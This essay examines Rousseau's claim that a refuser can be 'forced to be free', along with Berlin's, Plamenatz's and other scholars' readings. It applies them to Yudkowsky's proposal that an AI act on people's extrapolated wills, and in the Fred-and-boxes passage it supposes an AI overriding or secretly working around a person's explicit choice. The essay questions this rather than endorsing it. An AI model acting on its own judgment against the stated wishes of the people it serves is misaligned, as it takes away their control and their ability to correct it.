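# Rousseau's "forced to be free" and an AI that follows people's extrapolated wills over their objections

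## What Rousseau's sentence says, and the AI proposal it is compared with

The phrase "forced to be free" comes from *The Social Contract* (1762), a short treatise on political authority by the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778). Rousseau holds that citizens owe obedience to the "general will", the will for the common good that each person has as a citizen and that law should express. If someone refuses to obey it, he writes, the whole body of citizens shall compel him to. In G. D. H. Cole's translation, Rousseau then says, "This means nothing less than that he will be forced to be free."

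The sentence bears on an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which may differ from what they say they want. An AI that did this while people protested would override them in the name of their own will, which is much the same thing Rousseau's harshest critics accuse him of defending.

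Cole's English is a little grander than the French of *Du contrat social*, which reads "ce qui ne signifie autre chose, sinon qu'on le forcera d'être libre" (which means nothing other than that one will force him to be free). Ian Johnston's modern translation, *On the Social Contract*, is closer, with "This simply means" where Cole has "nothing less than". The difference matters somewhat because in the French Rousseau is explaining what the compulsion amounts to. He treats compelling the man as the same act as forcing him to be free, rather than as a regrettable harm that freedom later makes up for. Scholars disagree about how he could have meant this, and it helps to begin with the problem he was trying to solve.

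### The problem of obeying only oneself

Rousseau opens his first chapter by saying that man is born free and is everywhere in chains, and asks what could make the chains legitimate. He argues that force cannot, since a robber's pistol is also a power and nobody thinks it creates a duty to hand over one's purse. Authority must therefore rest on agreement, and in Book I, chapter 6 (I.6) he works out what the agreement would have to achieve. People can no longer survive separately and must combine their strength. But a man's strength and liberty are his chief means of looking after himself, so he needs a way to pledge them to others without harming himself. This requires an association that protects each member's person and goods with the force of all, and in which each may still "obey himself alone, and remain as free as before".

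Rousseau's solution, which at first sounds like the opposite of freedom, is for each member to give himself and all his rights to the whole community. Rousseau thinks the transfer is safe because it is complete. Everyone gives up the same, so nobody has an interest in making the terms harsh. Nobody keeps a right that would let him judge his own disputes with the public. If he could do so on one point, he would soon want to do so on every point, and the association would collapse or become a tyranny. And each person gains the same right over every other member that he gives them over himself, so he gives himself to no one in particular.

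Suppose the assembly of a small republic votes on a tax to maintain the roads. One citizen votes against it, loses, and refuses to pay. By the reasoning of I.6, he already has some protection, because the people who voted for the tax must also pay it and had no motive to set it higher than the roads require. He also has no special standing to exempt himself. If thinking the tax unwise released him from paying it, his neighbour could be released from the law against theft by thinking that law unwise.

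### The person who refuses

In chapter I.7 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau begins by observing that every citizen has two capacities. He belongs to the Sovereign, Rousseau's name for the people when they make law, and he is also a subject who lives under that law. For example, a citizen who sat in the assembly that passed a tax is also liable for it. In a sense, he has made a contract with himself. An old legal maxim held that such promises do not bind, but Rousseau replies that owing something to oneself differs from owing it to a whole of which one is a part.

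He next asks who needs a guarantee against whom. Subjects need none against the Sovereign, he argues, because it consists entirely of them and so can have no interest contrary to theirs, and because a body cannot wish to hurt all its members. He promises to show later that it cannot hurt any one of them in particular. But the Sovereign does need a guarantee against its subjects. Much of the case for compulsion depends on this asymmetry. Anyone who thinks that an assembly can have interests of its own, or can let most of its members profit at the expense of a few, has reason to doubt that the tax collector's compulsion is justified.

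Subjects need watching because each has a "particular will" as a private individual, which may conflict with the general will he has as a citizen. John T. Scott, in *The Identity of the General Will*, stresses that both wills are in the same man, against interpreters who place the general will somewhere above the citizens. Rousseau supports him in IV.1, where he says that even a citizen who sells his vote does not extinguish the general will in himself but only evades it. Apart from his private gain, he wants the common good as strongly as anyone. Similarly, the man who will not pay the tax still wants good roads, and he would be indignant if everybody else stopped paying.

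The man Rousseau describes comes to see what he owes as a "gratuitous contribution", one that the others would hardly miss but that is a burden for him to pay. Since the state is not a man, he may also regard it as a mere fiction, in which case he seems to wrong nobody by not paying. He wants a citizen's rights without a subject's duties. Scott calls him a "would-be free rider", which seems an accurate description. Rousseau says the body politic would perish if this attitude spread.

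The rule that follows applies to "whoever refuses", and not everyone who refuses is a free rider. The man in the example may be withholding his money because he honestly believes the road will ruin the republic, and he may be ready to go to prison for saying so. The rule covers him, but nothing in I.7, including Rousseau's account of why people refuse, addresses someone who has carefully weighed the common good and still refuses.

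The rule itself is part of the contract. Rousseau writes that, to keep the contract from being an empty formula, its members tacitly undertake that the whole body will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will. This undertaking gives force to all the others. The refuser and the other members have all promised it to one another, so when the collector returns with two constables, they are enforcing an agreement that the refuser made too.

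That would explain why the compulsion is fair, but not why it should make him free. Rousseau gives a reason for that in the same sentence, where he says that the condition he has described, by giving each citizen to his country, "secures him against all personal dependence". A person is personally dependent when he is subject to someone else's will because he needs that person or cannot resist them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* compares this dependence with the condition of a slave or a serf. It also finds in the passage an idea of freedom that Rousseau does not name there, in which the law protects each person from being subject to any other particular person's will. In the road example, if payment became optional, the upkeep might fall to the one landowner rich enough to afford it, and everyone else, including the refuser, would need his permission to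 use the road.

That reason concerns how every citizen stands in relation to other people, not what the refuser would want if he were wiser. But a few lines earlier, Rousseau says the same man has a general will of his own, which the law expresses and which he is now resisting. A reader can therefore take the sentence to mean that compulsion protects the refuser from other people's power, that it carries out his own will against his inclination, or both. Rousseau does not say which of these justifies the compulsion. He says, though, that without the condition civil obligations would be "absurd, tyrannical, and liable to the most frightful abuses", so he plainly saw it as a safeguard against tyranny.

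### Natural, civil and moral liberty

It would help to know which kind of freedom the refuser receives. In I.8, immediately afterwards, Rousseau distinguishes three.

Natural liberty is the freedom people have without a state. Each person has a right to anything he can get, and only his own strength limits him. People give this up in the social contract. The loss may be smaller than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a right to everything is worth almost nothing when many others hold the same right and compete for the same goods.

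They gain civil liberty, the freedom a citizen has within the limits set by the general will. They also gain property, which rests on a recognised title, whereas mere possession rests on force or on having arrived first. The man who refuses the tax in effect wants natural liberty when the collector comes, so that he can keep whatever money he can hold by force, but he also wants civil liberty, so that the constables will protect that money from thieves.

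Moral liberty, for Rousseau, is self-mastery. He writes that following appetite alone is slavery and that "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty". He presents this as something one might add to his account, then immediately drops it, saying that he has already said too much on the subject and that the philosophical meaning of "liberty" is not his present concern.

The refuser cannot be getting natural liberty, since that is what he is trying to keep. Civil liberty fits the reason given in I.7 well enough, because that reason is about protection from other people under law. Moral liberty is the hard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it appears almost as an afterthought, yet answers most directly to the demand in I.6 that each person obey only himself. Both points are true, but they support different readings. If Rousseau had meant the famous sentence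 to be about self-mastery, he would hardly have introduced the idea a chapter late and set it aside two sentences afterwards. Yet the test he set for his whole theory is that each person "obey himself alone", which already sounds like following a law one prescribes to oneself.

### The citizen who loses the vote

The man in the example voted against the tax and later refused to pay it. Rousseau deals with these two acts in different parts of the book. He discusses losing the vote only in Book IV, chapter 2, on the counting of votes, and his answer there differs from the one in I.7.

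Rousseau says that only one law, the social contract, needs unanimous consent. Those who oppose the contract when it is made stay outside it, as "foreigners among citizens", but do not invalidate it. Once the state exists, living in its territory counts as consent. In a note, he limits this to free states, because elsewhere family, property, necessity, violence or the lack of any refuge may keep a man in a country against his will. After the contract, the majority binds everyone else. He then raises the obvious objection and asks how people who voted no can be both free and subject to laws they have not agreed to.

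Rousseau replies that the question is badly put. The citizen consents to all the laws, including those passed in spite of him and those that punish him when he breaks one. The general will is the constant will of all the members, and it makes them citizens and free. So when the assembly votes on the road tax, each member is asked whether the tax conforms to the general will, which is his own will too, and not exactly whether he approves of it. Each gives his opinion on that, and the count of votes settles it. A citizen in the minority learns that he "was mistaken" about what the general will was. Had his opinion prevailed, he would have got something other than what he willed, and so would not have been free.

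Cole's translation needs correcting in two places here. He writes that the outvoted citizen would have achieved "the opposite" of his will, but Rousseau wrote only "autre chose", something else. Cole also says that people find the general will by counting votes, while Rousseau wrote that a "déclaration" of it is drawn from the count. Scott emphasizes this word. On his account, the general will is fundamentally something that each citizen has, and the vote declares it.

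The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many commentators find Rousseau's argument unconvincing. A man can accept that a vote binds him without accepting that it has shown him to be wrong. And if the question put to the vote has a right answer, the majority can presumably get it wrong too. Rousseau partly concedes this in the next paragraph, where he says the argument presupposes that the qualities of the general will still reside in the majority. When they no longer do, he says, liberty is impossible whichever side a man takes.

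Rousseau offers the outvoted citizen some signs of whether that condition still holds. Near-unanimity suggests that the general will is dominant, and long debates and tumult suggest that private interests have taken over. But unanimity also returns when people have fallen into servitude, and fear and flattery turn voting into acclamation. His example is the Roman senate under the emperors. Tacitus relates that under Otho the senators cursed his rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius ever came to power, he could not tell what any one of them had said. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that the general will is dominant. Rousseau also advises that the graver the question, the closer the vote should be to unanimity before it carries. This is sensible, but somewhat at odds with the idea that any majority proves the minority mistaken.

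The outvoted citizen of IV.2 and the refuser of I.7 are easy to confuse, especially when one man is both. Rousseau would tell the outvoted citizen that he made an error of judgment, but nobody will force him to pay the tax if he now pays it willingly. The refuser does face force, but Rousseau does not tell him in I.7 that he has made a mistake. He may understand his private interest perfectly well, and he might even have voted for the tax. A critic who merges the two cases gets a more alarming doctrine than either, that the community may force people because they are mistaken about what they themselves want. Rousseau does not state this outright in either chapter, though he comes close in IV.2, where he asks how a man can be free and yet "forced to conform to wills that are not his own".

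A note to the same passage is often quoted against Rousseau. He reports that in Genoa the word "Libertas" appears on the front of the prisons and on the irons of the galley convicts, and he calls this use of the motto fine and just. He explains that only wrongdoers prevent the citizen from being free, and that a country with all of them in the galleys would enjoy the most perfect liberty. The tone is chilling, but the reasoning is about everyone else's liberty, since the convict is in chains so that he cannot take away other people's freedom. That is a more ordinary thought than the one in I.7, where the man under compulsion is himself supposed to be free. The note's placement blurs this difference. Rousseau attached it to his remark that all members of the state are free through the general will, directly after saying that a citizen consents even to the laws that punish him. By that reasoning,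 the convict would be free too, and the word on his irons would apply to him.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with an example. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but in a sense wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their "volition". A plainer name is their extrapolated will, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought better and were more as they wish to be. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that an AI work this out for all of humanity and act on the wishes that people's extrapolated wills share. Where the extrapolated wills diverge, the AI would hold back. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition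 (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, adds that CEV is far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI.

Like the citizen who lost the vote, Fred asked for one thing and is then told that his own will was for another. The claim is much easier to believe in Fred's case, because he can open the box, whereas the citizen has only the vote count to go by. Yudkowsky lists several ways of helping Fred. One could advise him to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, move the diamond into box A without telling him, or let him choose wrongly and learn from it. Unlike advice, destroying box A takes the decision away from Fred, but that may not trouble anyone very much if he would be grateful afterwards.

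This begins to matter when Fred is not grateful. Suppose someone has explained everything to him, and he answers that he has heard the argument and still disagrees. In Yudkowsky's view, that reply settles the matter between two people. Fred is now in the position of the man at the door, except that he has not sat in an assembly or promised anyone anything, and he faces a machine that may well be more accurate than he is about where the diamond is. What may the machine do to him if he still says no?

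## Berlin's reading: coercion described as freedom

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, most feared one answer to that question, that a man who says no may really have said yes. He thought a long line of European thinkers had given rulers this answer, and he put Rousseau near the head of the line. He devoted a talk to Rousseau in his 1952 BBC radio series *Freedom and Its Betrayal*, but the argument is clearer in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford, which he reprinted in 1969.

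### Two kinds of liberty and two selves

Berlin distinguished two meanings of "liberty". A person's "negative" liberty is the area in which he can act without other people obstructing him. "Positive" liberty concerns who is in control, and it comes from the wish to be one's own master. A society can have one without the other. A tolerant despot might leave his subjects alone in most things while giving them no say in government, and a democracy might interfere with everything its citizens do even though they all have a say. Berlin counted the wish for positive liberty among the deepest interests of mankind, but he objected to what people had done with the idea of being one's own master.

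If a man can be his own master, part of him must rule and part must obey. This is a natural enough way to talk. Someone who gives in to a craving he detests may say afterwards that he was not himself. But people can also use the metaphor to argue for compulsion. For the man who will not pay the road tax, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The man consists of two selves. His "real" self is rational and takes the long view. His "empirical" self is the man his neighbours know, with his appetites and resentments, and it is this self that refuses to pay.
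2. The real self has rational aims. Reason is the same in everybody, so these aims cannot clash with the rational aims of anyone else. If the road is a rational project, his real self wants it and wants to pay for it.
3. A ruler who is more rational than the man can know these aims better than he does. The ruler need only consult his own reason, since the man's reason, if he listened to it, would give the same answer.
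4. Force that serves these aims therefore carries out the man's own will. The constables have not overridden him. They have helped him against his lower nature, and he is free while they do it.

As Berlin describes, some thinkers make matters worse by placing the real self outside the individual, in a church, nation or state of which he is only a part. It then no longer matters whether anything in him wants what he is forced to do.

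Berlin says these steps are historically and psychologically intelligible but not logically valid. He particularly rejects the assumption that all rational aims must fit together, because he thinks people have many ends and some of them are incompatible. One citizen may want the road because he cares about trade, and another may oppose it because he cares about quiet. If Berlin is right, neither is necessarily reasoning badly, and there is no single rational answer for a ruler to find in both of them.

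Still, the argument starts from something most people accept, which is that coercion is sometimes right. Parents and governments compel children to go to school. John Stuart Mill, who generally defended leaving people alone, would let a bystander seize a man about to step on to a collapsing bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man presumably does not want to fall. Berlin agrees that it can be right to coerce people for the sake of justice or public health when they would pursue these goals themselves if they were more enlightened. So he needs to explain how a person can accept all this and still reject the conclusion about the constables.

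### The "monstrous impersonation"

Berlin's explanation depends on how the person using force describes it. Suppose an official vaccinates a man against smallpox while two assistants hold his arms. The official might say, "I am forcing you because it may save your life." Or he might say, "Nobody is forcing you, because your real self agrees." The man is vaccinated by force either way, but in the first case the official admits that he has interfered with the man's freedom and accepts that he must justify it. In the second, he denies that there is anything to justify.

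Berlin allows that coercing someone for his own good may benefit him and may even "enlarge the scope" of his liberty. A man vaccinated against his will may live another forty years and make many choices in them. The official who forces him can honestly believe that the man loses no freedom on balance, but must admit to taking some away now. As Berlin puts it, "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed", however good the cause. When a television interviewer asked him in 1962 what freedom meant, he said that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". He also spoke well of Thomas Hobbes, who defended a very powerful sovereign but did not pretend that its subjects were free.

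The official who denies using force commits what Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation", which he defines as "equating what X would choose if he were something he is not" with what X actually chooses. The man might well accept the vaccine if he understood medicine. That might be an excellent reason to vaccinate him, but it does not mean that he has accepted it.

Apart from being false, the signature has two bad effects. First, if the man is taken to have consented, the official no longer has to keep the force in proportion to the benefit, because he has nothing to weigh against the benefit. Second, the man's objections no longer count. In the doctrine Berlin describes, everyone would approve a rational law so far as he is rational, so anyone who disapproves must to that extent be irrational, and the man's protest becomes evidence that he needs the treatment. This seems the most serious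 part of the charge, because a ruler who reasons like this could be wrong about everything and never learn it from the people he is hurting.

An official who admits to using force may still have no right to use it. Berlin quotes Kant's remark that paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable, and explains that this is because it insults a person who is determined to live by his own purposes, whether or not they are rational. But by admitting to force, the official at least acknowledges that the man has refused, so the two of them, or a court, can argue about it.

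Taken literally, Berlin's definition covers too much. The man at the bridge does not know that it is about to collapse, so what he would choose if he knew is also what he would choose if he were something he is not. Yet it hardly seems monstrous to say that he does not want to drown. The difference is presumably that he already has this wish and lacks only a fact, whereas a miser who would pay for the road if he were public-spirited lacks the wish. Berlin's charge is more convincing the more a person would have to change before he agreed. It also depends on what others then say about him, and one would have to ask the same about an AI that overruled Fred.

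### How much of this is in Rousseau

In the main text of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin discusses Rousseau's social contract as a whole and never quotes "forced to be free". He says that Rousseau uses "liberty" to mean each citizen's share in a public power that may interfere with every aspect of anyone's life. He also reports an objection from Benjamin Constant, a liberal who had lived through the French Revolution. Rousseau had claimed that a man who gives himself to all gives himself to nobody, but Constant could not see why a sovereign made up of everybody would not oppress one of its members if it chose to.

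The radio talk comes closer to the doctrine of the two selves. In it, Berlin has Rousseau ask what would happen if a man's chains were rules he made for himself, rather than ones others put on him, because obeying them was the fullest expression of his nature. The chains would then no longer bind him, since "Self-control is freedom." According to Berlin, Rousseau gradually comes to think that people should want to be joined together in just the way the state forcibly joins them.

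Rousseau offers some better evidence for Berlin's reading than Berlin uses. In II.6 he writes that individuals see the good and reject it, and that they "must be compelled to bring their wills into conformity with their reason". In the same chapter, he says there is no need to ask how people can be both free and subject to the laws, because the laws merely record their own wills. Taken alone, these sentences are very close to Berlin's argument. But Rousseau does not give any wise man the power to compel them. The passage leads up to his account of the legislator, an exceptional person who drafts a people's laws, and in II.7 he denies this person any right to enact them. Only a free vote of the people can show that the legislator's proposals agree with the general will.

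Christopher Brooke, a historian of political thought, is much harsher about Berlin's use of "forced to be free". His *Isaiah Berlin and the Origins of the 'Totalitarian' Rousseau* (2017) argues that this use has "literally nothing to do with the argument" Rousseau was making. Brooke traces the vocabulary of true selves and real wills to British philosophers of the late nineteenth century, above all Bernard Bosanquet and T. H. Green, whose influence Berlin's teachers were trying to throw off. Quentin Skinner's London Review of Books essay *A Third Concept of Liberty* similarly finds that Berlin repeats Bosanquet's phrasing about the "real" or "ideal" self almost word for word. Berlin's own quotations also suggest that the idea came from later writers. He quotes Fichte, a German writing a generation after Rousseau, when he wants a philosopher who says outright that compulsion is justified by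 the insight it will produce.

The historian Jacob Talmon was less hesitant. In *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), he traced modern despotism to a strand of eighteenth-century French democratic thought, with Rousseau at the centre of his account. In a passage that the magazine Quadrant quotes, Talmon says this outlook assumes a preordained, harmonious scheme of things and recognises only the political plane of existence. If such a scheme exists, anyone who opposes it is merely an obstacle to it.

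Berlin and Talmon were friends, and Berlin thought the book was broadly right. But in a letter to Talmon of 30 December 1952, which Brooke prints, Berlin is much less confident than in his talk on Rousseau, broadcast less than two months earlier. He asks why the two of them think Rousseau the father of totalitarianism, and struggles to find the reason. He thinks Rousseau's advice to keep selfish and sectional interests out of the assembly is sensible. He notes that everyone there may speak, and that most democratic bodies, including Quaker meetings, expect the losers to conform after a decision. He is left with two complaints. Rousseau believed that political questions have objectively true answers and that he had a guaranteed method for finding them, and he took the metaphor of society as a single body too far. "Is this all? or is there more to complain of?" Berlin writes, and adds that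 he does not feel sure.

### A law the refuser helped to make

The most obvious reply on Rousseau's behalf is that the man who is forced to be free is breaking a law he had a share in making. Rousseau insists in a note to II.2 of *The Social Contract* that a will is general only if every vote is counted. This answers the part of Berlin's argument in which a ruler claims to know the man's aims better than he does, since no such ruler appears in I.7.

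The reply also answers the charge of impersonation, at least when the man is a free rider. He already wants good roads and has promised to help pay for them, so nobody has to imagine him wiser or kinder to attribute that will to him. The reply is much weaker when the man sincerely thinks the road will ruin the republic. In IV.2, the assembly tells such a man, after he loses the vote, that his will is not what he says it is, and Berlin's charge seems fair there.

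A share in making the law does not by itself make a man free when others enforce it against him. Berlin borrows Mill's point that democratic government is not the government of each by himself but "of each by the rest". The man's earlier agreement is not enough either. "If I sell myself into slavery, am I the less a slave?" Berlin asks. Rousseau would give the same answer, since he argues in I.4 that no one can validly give up his liberty, because to do so is to give up being a man. So to call the refuser free, Rousseau has to show that the contract leaves him free, not merely that he consented to it.

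Rousseau's wording offers a better defence. He says openly that the man will be *forced*, whereas Berlin's dishonest official denies that there is any force. Rousseau denies only that the force leaves the man less free, which would be consistent if it also secured him a freedom he would otherwise lose. He also acknowledges a loss in I.8, where he lists natural liberty among the things that people give up. But in II.4 he decides that there has been no real renunciation, only an advantageous exchange, even though people give something up in a good exchange too. He adds that citizens under proper laws "obey no-one but their own will", which is just the sort of claim that worried Berlin.

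### What the sovereign may demand

In II.4 Rousseau also keeps his promise from I.7 to show that the sovereign cannot hurt any particular member. He argues that the general will must come from all and apply to all. Voters who must carry a burden themselves have a reason to be fair, but this reason disappears when the assembly turns to one named person, because the others are then judging something foreign to them. The sovereign may therefore never lay heavier charges on one subject than on another. The assembly can tax everybody for the road, but it cannot charge the man extra because he argued against it. It also may not impose anything useless to the community, and he may use whatever liberty the general rules leave him as he likes.

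This partly answers Constant. It also shows that Rousseau did not give the state a claim on the whole of a citizen's life, since each person gives up only as much of his liberty as it is important for the community to control. But Rousseau adds at once that the sovereign is "sole judge of what is important", so the assembly itself draws the frontiers that Berlin wanted no assembly to be able to cross. The ban on singling people out is also weaker than it looks. In II.6 Rousseau lets the law create classes of citizens so long as it names nobody, so an assembly could put a heavy charge on all mill owners in a republic that has one mill. And in II.5, a page or two after setting out the limits, he says that a citizen ought to die when the government tells him that the state needs it.

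The limits therefore restrict the force that Rousseau's state may use, though less firmly than a liberal would like. They do not answer Berlin's complaint about how Rousseau describes that force, because a state could confine itself to mild and equal laws and still tell every prisoner that he was only obeying himself.

### What Rousseau meant and what others made of it

Many scholars have rejected the totalitarian reading outright. *The Meaning of Rousseau*, a 1970s survey of these disputes, calls it probably the most fashionable interpretation then current and traces it to a 1943 article by Robert Nisbet. John W. Chapman replied in 1956 that Rousseau, "far from being a totalitarian, is not even a majoritarian democrat". He thought the general will was remarkably like the modern liberal idea of a state that governs by deliberation. Peter Gay and R. A. Leigh both attacked the totalitarian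 reading in 1964. *The Meaning of Rousseau* sides with them, arguing that it is a mistake to read much later concerns into Rousseau's words.

This is a strong answer to Talmon, who was making a claim about Rousseau's doctrine, but a weaker one to Berlin. It shows that Rousseau did not intend the result, but Berlin can grant this because he was describing how an idea that began with the freedom of the individual turned into something its originators would have hated. Berlin's historical account might also still be right. As *The Meaning of Rousseau* itself points out, a writer can influence people who misunderstand him, and the French revolutionaries honoured Rousseau in their assembly with busts that did not look much like him.

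Berlin's objection to calling force freedom does not depend on what Rousseau wrote. To answer it, a defender has to say what freedom the man gains while two constables are taking his money, without pretending that he has consented. John Plamenatz, who later held Berlin's chair at Oxford, looked for the answer in how compulsion might help a man master himself. He also warned against calling Rousseau a liberal just because others had called him a totalitarian.

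## Plamenatz's reading: compulsion and mastery of oneself

John Plamenatz (1912–1975) wrote about Rousseau for much of his career. His best-known book, *Man and Society* (1963), has a long chapter on Rousseau, and in 1965 he published an essay titled "On le forcera d'être libre", which Maurice Cranston and Richard Peters reprinted in *Hobbes and Rousseau* (1972). In late 1974 he finished writing a course of lectures for Cambridge, seven of them on Rousseau, but he had a stroke a few weeks later and never gave them. They appeared posthumously as *Machiavelli, Hobbes, and Rousseau* (2012). Fisher (2013), in *Book Review*, treats them as the product of another decade's thinking after *Man and Society*.

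### Two liberties and a clumsy sentence

In the essay, Plamenatz distinguishes two kinds of liberty in Rousseau. One, which corresponds to civil liberty, is "a right or an ability which individuals enjoy in a community". The other, moral liberty, is "a relation of the individual to himself". For Rousseau, he adds, the rules a community imposes on its members are also rules that each member imposes on himself, but only "when certain conditions hold". Thévenon (2014), in *Pride and Virtue in the Political Thought of Jean-Jacques Rousseau*, quotes this passage and a similar one from the lectures, in which Plamenatz compares the citizen with Emile, the pupil in Rousseau's book on education. Emile is free because he follows rules he has prescribed to himself, and citizens are morally free because they themselves made the laws that bind them.

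So Plamenatz does think that Rousseau's citizens have moral liberty, but he is much less willing to say that force gives it to them. Waśkiewicz (2016), in *Nam współcześni*, a Polish review of the lectures, translates his remarks on the "forced to be free" sentence. Plamenatz thinks it absurd to say that one can literally force anyone to be free. But he sees nothing absurd, and no danger to freedom, in lawfully punishing someone who breaks a law passed by an assembly he belongs to on the same terms as everyone else, because membership commits him to obey and therefore to accept the penalty if he does not.

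According to Waśkiewicz, Plamenatz regards the sentence as merely clumsy and sees the real threat to freedom in Rousseau's claim that the general will is never wrong. Fisher also finds Plamenatz especially troubled by the general will. This worry differs from Berlin's objection to people who call force freedom, because an assembly that believes it cannot be wrong might admit that it is using force and still never listen to anyone it punishes.

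Plamenatz's version of the sentence is easier to accept than Rousseau's, but it is weaker. Plamenatz holds that punishment does not threaten the man's freedom, whereas Rousseau says that compulsion makes him free. Marques, in *Forçar-nos a ser livres?*, warns against softening Rousseau's paradoxes to make them more palatable, and recalls that Rousseau preferred being a man of paradoxes to being a man of prejudices. If the sentence is more than a slip, the force must supply some kind of freedom, and moral liberty is an obvious candidate. Rousseau says that following appetite alone is slavery, so a discipline that stops a man from doing so might help to free him. Plamenatz does not go that far in these passages, and the claim needs its own argument.

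### What the compelled person must already accept

Suppose a man who has lost a lot of money at a casino gives his bank card to two friends on a Wednesday and asks them to keep it until Monday, even if he begs for it. On Saturday he begs, and they refuse. They are constraining him and can admit it, but they are also helping him do what he set out to do. They know this because he told them, so they do not have to work out what a wiser man in his place would want.

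The friends' refusal counts as help because the gambler had already made the rule his own and had asked them to enforce it in this way. It also matters that on Saturday he is acting on a craving that he had himself described as the obstacle. If the friends had taken the card because they thought gambling was stupid, they would have been imposing their own rule. If they had locked him in a cellar, they would have been doing something he never asked for. And if he told them calmly the following Tuesday that he had thought it over and meant to gamble a small sum each month, they could not keep the card and claim to be serving his purpose.

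It may be hard to tell a craving from a change of mind, since people who badly want something can argue for it very well. The friends could deal with this by letting him cancel the arrangement after a few days' delay. In III.18 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau allows the citizen a cruder way out. The citizen can renounce his membership by leaving the country, but not to escape a duty when his country needs him.

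The man who will not pay the road tax because he would rather let others pay still wants the road, wants everyone else to pay, and has joined in the undertaking to compel whoever refuses. Marques sets out the resulting argument that someone who wants the benefits of a stable society must also want the penalties that keep it stable, including penalties against himself, so the coercion agrees with a will he has already given. But Marques then asks the reader to consider bankers, large landowners and businessmen who would prefer an exemption. They may comply because they calculate that the penalty would cost them more, but they will hardly agree that this has made them freer.

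Their disagreement does not settle the matter, because the gambler would not agree on Saturday either. But the gambler will probably agree on Monday, while the landowner may never agree. The landowner has coolly calculated that the others will maintain the road without him, and no craving has overcome him. Rousseau's refuser in I.7 sounds more like this landowner than like the gambler, since he compares what the payment costs him with how little the others would miss it. Calling the landowner a slave to appetite would require stretching "appetite" to cover every private interest, and it would be an odd description of a man who seems entirely in command of himself.

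The argument works even less well for the citizen who refuses because he believes the road will ruin the republic. He has thought about what he may support and keeps to his conclusion despite the consequences for him, which is close to what Rousseau means by moral liberty. Plamenatz's point about punishment may still apply to him, since he belongs to the assembly and, like many who break laws for reasons of conscience, may think he ought to accept the penalty. But the constables are not helping him to master himself, and if anything they are making him break a law he has prescribed to himself.

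Someone else might accept neither the road nor the assembly's authority. He may be one of the people who, as Rousseau admits, are kept in the country only by necessity or violence. The force then serves no purpose of his. The constables could still justify it by what he owes his neighbours or by the protection the law gives him. But to say they were freeing him from himself, they would have to suppose a hidden self that agreed with them, which is Berlin's "real" self again. The argument from self-mastery therefore answers Berlin only where a person has actually adopted the rule and agreed that others may hold him to it.

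Even the gambler's case is imperfect. He stays at home on Saturday because he has no card, and a man who cannot break a rule is not quite obeying it. The best reply is probably that he governed himself on Wednesday, when he foresaw his weakness and took precautions against it. But on this reply he exercised moral liberty by making the request, and the force was only a consequence of it. The reply therefore doesn't apply to someone who never asked to be overruled, such as Fred with his two boxes.

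### The order of Rousseau's chapters

Rousseau's text raises a separate difficulty for this reading. He explains "forced to be free" in terms of personal dependence and mentions moral liberty only briefly, in the next chapter.

Thévenon strengthens this objection by pointing out that Rousseau does not mention moral liberty again in the three remaining books. He also notes that in I.8 Rousseau says people lose natural liberty and gain civil liberty "by the social contract", but counts moral liberty among the gains of "the civil state". In that chapter, the civil state means life in society generally, including societies that degrade people below their natural condition. Moral liberty therefore need not come from the general will.

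Rousseau's other works also seem to separate the two liberties. In his novel *Julie, ou la Nouvelle Héloïse*, the Genevans are citizens of a free republic, but they are so attached to money that they would be poor models of self-mastery. In *Emile et Sophie*, the unfinished sequel to *Emile*, Thévenon finds that slavery is compatible with moral freedom and even congenial to it. If a slave can have moral liberty and a free citizen can lack it, it would be strange if being forced to pay a tax gave someone moral liberty.

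Thévenon adds that anyone who makes moral liberty the true goal of the contract will find Berlin's charge much harder to answer. The state would then have a reason to treat its citizens as Emile's tutor treats his pupil, shaping their desires as well as their conduct. He prefers John Hope Mason's view that the clause expresses something that follows from any rule of law.

The best answer to the objection comes from the opening of I.8, immediately after the famous paragraph. Rousseau says there that the civil state replaces instinct with justice. A man who had considered only himself now finds himself "forced to act on different principles, and to consult his reason" before his inclinations. The French verb is *forcer*, as in "forced to be free." I.7 has just described a man whose particular will pulls against his general will. So Rousseau writes about inner conflict both before and after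 the "forced to be free" sentence, even though he names moral liberty only later. His remark that the philosophical meaning of liberty is not his subject "here" might apply only to that step of the argument. Thévenon considers this possibility, but thinks it leaves Rousseau's later silence unexplained.

This answer shows that Rousseau connected law with self-mastery, but not that self-mastery was his reason for the clause. He uses "car" (for) to introduce the point about personal dependence, and he doesn't connect the clause to moral liberty in this way. In I.8, the whole experience of living under law also forces a man to consult his reason, rather than the constables' visit. It seems more likely that law gives citizens the occasion to master themselves, while compulsion protects them from one another. Plamenatz's lectures are compatible with this reading. The review of *Machiavelli, Hobbes,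 and Rousseau* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that freedom for Rousseau lay partly in a man's "not being subject to the will of others".

### How a person comes to have a general will

The gambler has a purpose before his friends restrain him, and Plamenatz's lawbreaker already belongs to the assembly that punishes him. Steven Affeldt (1999) is interested in how a person reaches that point. In *The Force of Freedom*, he interprets the undertaking to compel refusers as part of Rousseau's account of how an individual changes from a "stupid, limited animal" into a fully human being with moral freedom. The phrase comes from I.8, where Rousseau says that a man ought to bless the moment that made this change in him, if the abuses of his new condition did not so often degrade him. On this reading, forcing helps explain how a person comes to have a general will, and with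 it the ability to live by a rule of his own.

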